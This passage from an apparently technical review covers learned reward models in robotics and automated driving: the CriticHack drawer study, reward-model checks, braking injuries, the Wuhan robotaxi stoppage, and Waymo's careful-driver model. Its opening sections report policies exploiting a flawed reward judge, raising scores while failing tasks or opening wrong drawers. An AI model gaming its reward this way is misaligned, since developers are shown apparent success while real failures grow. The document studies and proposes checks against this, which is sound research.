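This fails when the judge consistently rewards a particular kind of failure. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy using only a vision-language model's reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because it had learned to produce situations that the model wrongly scored as successes.

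### Opening the wrong drawer

A policy can also exploit a reward model while succeeding more often at its task. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of several. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. Training on the simulator's true measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed wrong-drawer failures. Another reward model, RoboReward 8B, had the same problem as Robometer.

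The researchers then ran the policies on a physical robot arm without further training. Before reward training, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of 120 trials. After training with Robometer, it did so in 24.2 per cent. Its success rate also rose, from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent, so a developer who tracked only success would have seen an improvement.

Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because in most failures the robot made little progress on any drawer, which made them easy to recognise.

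Both outcomes became more common because of how training changes the probability of each attempt. Many methods maximise reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under the best policy for this objective, the probability of each attempt is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

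Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. As a simplification, suppose every attempt gets the average score for its type, and β is 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before training | Score | Multiplier | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
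| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Successes score highest, but wrong-drawer failures still become more common because they score well above the average attempt. The same could happen on the street with the van. If most of a policy's plans leave the road or stop for no reason, and the reward model scores careful and reckless passes almost equally, training would make both kinds of pass more common. The policy would complete a larger share of its trips but put the pedestrian in more danger.

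### Checking a reward before training

Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, the failure of interest or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score for the failure of interest with the average for the attempts it could replace.

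If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. This check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube beside a similar decoy, and the researchers correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

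The check works only if someone knows which failure to look for and the starting policy produces it at least occasionally. It would probably have missed the fast spinning in Reacher, which was rare or absent before training.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures. Changing the videos that Robometer scored was more effective. After each simulated attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the video again and scored the new version. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials and succeeded about as often as those trained on the original reward.

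The researchers also tried a simpler fix, setting the reward to zero whenever the robot moved another object. This failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers slightly and were wrongly penalised.

### From robots to driving

Luo and colleagues' check could apply fairly directly to driving, because many driving methods also penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. A developer could also use the check to detect false penalties. They could sample a policy's plans for passing a parked van, identify the careful ones using physics or expert review, and compare their average score with that of the other plans. If the careful plans score lower, training will tend to make them rarer.

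The repair is harder to apply to driving, because a reckless pass doesn't leave an object that a program could put back. A driving simulator could instead replay the same pass with the pedestrian stepping out and score that version too, but the robot experiments don't show how well this would work.

The size of the effects in driving is also unknown. Tien and colleagues used small networks and lists of measurements, and their policies did not start from human driving. A driving policy that begins by imitating people may drift less, although the drawer policies had learned the task before reward training and still got worse in one respect. Robot tasks are also easier to score, because a drawer is either open or closed at the end, whereas a dangerous pass usually ends with nobody hurt.

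None of these robot experiments trained a policy on people's judgements of danger. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people judged only whether the arm had succeeded. The racing-game experiment by Kazantzidis and colleagues came closer, but it used a simulation. A similar experiment with a physical vehicle on a closed track could measure how errors in human risk judgements combine with errors in the reward model.

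## Unneeded braking and stopping on public roads

Injury logs, crash reports and recalls show that automated cars can hurt people both by braking unnecessarily and by failing to brake in time, but they rarely show why. A car may brake needlessly because its sensors detected something that wasn't there, because a programmed rule made it stop, or because it was trained to avoid something that people had wrongly marked as dangerous. An investigator would need to know how the developer trained the policy before blaming a learned reward, and none of the incident accounts discussed here includes that information.

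### Injuries from sudden braking

TechCrunch obtained robotaxi test drivers' injury records from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 in cars run by Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, recorded 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

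Calculating an injury rate from these counts would require the distance the test drivers covered. Waymo's published driverless mileage doesn't include it, because these cars had people at the wheel. The counts also don't separate needless braking from hard braking that prevented a crash. If a developer labelled every painful stop as a mistake, the reward model would learn to penalise emergency braking too.

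Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, and blamed incorrect detections. If they are right, the error began in perception, before any reward could affect the cars' decisions.

Sudden braking can also hurt people outside the car. In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Zoox after two reports of motorcycles hitting the back of cars that had braked suddenly, according to The Washington Times (2024). A driving score could easily miss this harm. EPDMS, for example, penalises only collisions for which the car is at fault, and the rider behind usually gets the blame.

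NHTSA had opened a larger inquiry in February 2022, after 354 complaints that Teslas braked for no apparent reason, a problem drivers call phantom braking. The inquiry covered an estimated 416,000 cars, or about 1,200 for each complaint. This ratio doesn't measure how often phantom braking happens, because many drivers never complain and one complaint can describe several events.

The cause of unneeded braking is easier to identify when the software is public. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, reported in 2022 that harmless roadside objects, such as cardboard boxes and bicycles, could make open-source driving programs stop or abandon a manoeuvre. They found nine such flaws in Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. The cause was overcautious planning code rather than a reward learned from people. The researchers tested software, not a fleet in service, so their result doesn't show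 how often this happens on the road.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that calls to the police began at about 8:57 p.m. and that the police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause. A traffic officer said at least 100 robotaxis had stopped, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (The Standard). Apollo Go had over 1,000 driverless cars in the city (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so the failure may have stopped about a tenth of them.

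Police reported no injuries, but some passengers reportedly stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, adds that several cars rear-ended stopped vehicles.

The same commentary attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule that made the cars stop where they were. It gives no source for this, although one passenger said customer service had also blamed a network fault. Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes when the service partly resumed in August, mainly in outlying districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

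If the commentary is right, a fixed rule caused the stoppage and better human labels would not have prevented it. The case is still useful for reward design because it shows that stopping is not always safe. A faulty car can safely stop in a car park, but on an elevated highway it becomes an obstacle. A draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require automated cars to respond sensibly on their own when they lose their connection.

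A fault shared across a fleet can also make cars stop for no reason in many places at once, blocking roads all over a city. Waymo's cars caused similar disruption in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put traffic lights out.

### When engineers suppress false alarms

Developers can reduce needless braking by making the car wait for better evidence of danger, but the delay can lead to fatal crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle, and did not correctly predict her path.

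The software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. At 40 mph, a car covers about 18 metres in that second. The human supervisor was supposed to intervene, but she had been looking at her phone.

The delay was a deliberate design choice rather than learned behaviour. Training could make a car similarly slow to brake if the reward penalised false alarms too heavily. Waymo's rating rules, for instance, penalise needless braking half as much as a safety fault.

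SlashGear reports that Zoox issued a recall in July 2026 after one of its cars had trouble handling smoke. A recall identifies a defect the company has to fix, but doesn't necessarily show whether the car misread the scene or chose the wrong response to it.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these failures, the available comparisons suggest that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. One comparison is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the others are by Waymo itself.

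| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Likely to be reported to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | With injuries | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | Over 220 million, to March 2026 | With serious or fatal injuries | 94% fewer |
| Waymo | Over 220 million, to March 2026 | With any reported injury | 82% fewer |

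The 68 per cent reduction reported in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is based on 64 Waymo crashes, or about 1.3 per million miles, compared with about 4 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere between about 59 and 75 per cent. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

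To make the comparison fair, the IIHS researchers had to judge from each crash report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They also depended on Waymo for the mileage. No other major robotaxi operator volunteers this figure (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026), so nobody can calculate the same rate for Zoox.

Waymo (2026) covers more driving and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. In a later update, Waymo extends the total to 270 million miles and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury. Waymo has an obvious interest in such results, but the IIHS study supports the same conclusion.

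Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote, when Waymo's figures covered 127 million miles, that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven trip. Comparing equivalent trips is a stricter test than comparing crash rates across a city, because some roads in a city are more dangerous than others.

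Crash rates reflect needless braking only when it leads to a collision, so they would leave out the Phoenix test driver's injury if the car hit nothing. Because they include rear-end crashes, the low overall rates are evidence that needless braking does not cause many serious collisions in Waymo's driverless service.

Fault is less reliable for this purpose. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. But when a driver follows too closely and hits a car that braked for no reason, both mistakes contributed to the crash, even if the police blame only one.

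### What developers disclose about rewards

NVIDIA publishes an example of a reward for AlpaGym, its open tool for training driving policies in a closed-loop simulator. The example adds these terms:

- progress, multiplied by 1
- any collision, multiplied by −10
- leaving the road, multiplied by −5
- distance from a reference trajectory, multiplied by −0.01

None of these terms comes from human ratings or comparisons. If the reference is a recorded human drive, only the last term reflects human driving, and its weight is small.

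We can use a test devised by Knox and colleagues to roughly estimate how high the crash risk can be before this reward favours staying parked. If progress runs from 0 to 1 over a trip and we ignore the distance term, arriving earns 1, staying parked earns 0, and crashing halfway earns 0.5 − 10 = −9.5. Driving and staying parked then have the same average reward when there is one crash for every 9.5 successful trips.

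The same reward can also encourage very cautious braking. If a brief stop reduces progress by 2 per cent, the reward favours stopping whenever that lowers the chance of a collision by more than 0.02/10, or one in 500. This may be sensible for a real pedestrian, but the reward also favours braking when the perception software wrongly gives a shadow a 1 per cent chance of being a pedestrian. Nor does it discourage violent braking, because it has no penalty for discomfort or whiplash.

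NVIDIA describes the example as intentionally simple and advises developers to add terms for the failures they observe. It names comfort as a common addition. The example shows how hand-written rewards work, but it doesn't show what any car on public roads learned from.

Waymo has described a learned critic that finds poor driving in the company's records and helps to produce better training examples. Such a critic could learn from human ratings, rules or crash data, and each would introduce different errors. Researchers at Wayve, a British developer, ran the 2018 experiment that rewarded a car for the distance it drove without a takeover, but that experiment is not evidence about Wayve's current system. The complaints about phantom braking in Teslas describe only how the cars behaved, not their reward.

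### A careful driver as the standard

Comparing crash rates doesn't show whether a particular decision was right, and the average human is a low standard because the average includes drunk and drowsy drivers. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a different standard, the Reference Driver (ReD), which simulates how a careful and competent person would respond to the same danger. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, estimated when an attentive driver would react. ReD also estimates whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both.

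Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how the model works:

1. It estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast its image grows. It therefore misses small speed differences at long distances, as people do.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that follow traffic rules until the vehicle starts to break them.
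3. It adds up how badly its current plan suits these predictions, and makes a new plan only when the total passes a threshold.
4. It compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one that best balances avoiding a crash, keeping a safe margin, staying in lane, maintaining speed and avoiding harsh control.

In one simulation, the model follows another car at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds when that car brakes hard. The model takes 1.4 seconds to respond, with 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move from one pedal to the other.

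This gives a way to judge a decision by what a driver could have known at the time. A version of the model without random variation in its predictions swerved earlier and avoided every collision with an oncoming car that drifted into its lane. Schumann and colleagues don't consider this better driving, because the early swerve could have caused a crash if the oncoming car had turned back. A labeler who had watched the whole clip might easily reward the early swerve.

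Another version reacted as soon as it detected a change. It braked early and stopped completely when the oncoming car drifted only partly into its lane. Once stopped, it could no longer steer out of the way, and the oncoming car usually hit it. A reward that always favoured early braking would have reinforced this wrong decision.

The researchers compared the model with human data in three situations. They set its parameters by hand using the first two and left them unchanged for the third.

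| Situation | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | Earlier studies of response times and braking | Similar response times and braking force |
| Oncoming car enters the lane | 21 or 22 simulator drives for each of three angles | Similar manoeuvres and collisions, but different steering times at some angles |
| Car turns right without giving way | 26 simulator drives for each of two versions | Similar collisions, with median response times generally within 0.2 seconds |

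ReD also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming car drifted in at a medium angle, most participants crashed, and so did ReD in 82 per cent of simulations. The crash rate fell to 52 per cent when ReD compared ten times as many plans. ReD is therefore better as a minimum standard than as a target. A car that crashes where ReD would not has probably made a mistake, but even when ReD would also crash, the car might have been able to do better.

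Every comparison with human data involved a real threat, so the results give little evidence that ReD brakes as rarely as a careful person when there is no threat. A test for needless braking would need that evidence. Schumann and colleagues do show that the model becomes unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic without the assumption that others will follow the rules, so its rating of a needless stop would depend heavily on that assumption.

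*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* criticises earlier careful-driver models for focusing on safety and leaving out ride quality. ReD penalises harsh braking, but the human comparisons tested its collision avoidance, not passenger comfort.

Each test also included only one other vehicle, which never reacted to the model, and no pedestrians. Schumann and colleagues write that the model needs further work to represent how drivers notice someone stepping into the road. It also doesn't yet cover fog, darkness or several road users hidden behind obstacles. ReD therefore can't yet show whether a car should slow down and swing out around a van with a half-hidden pedestrian beside it.
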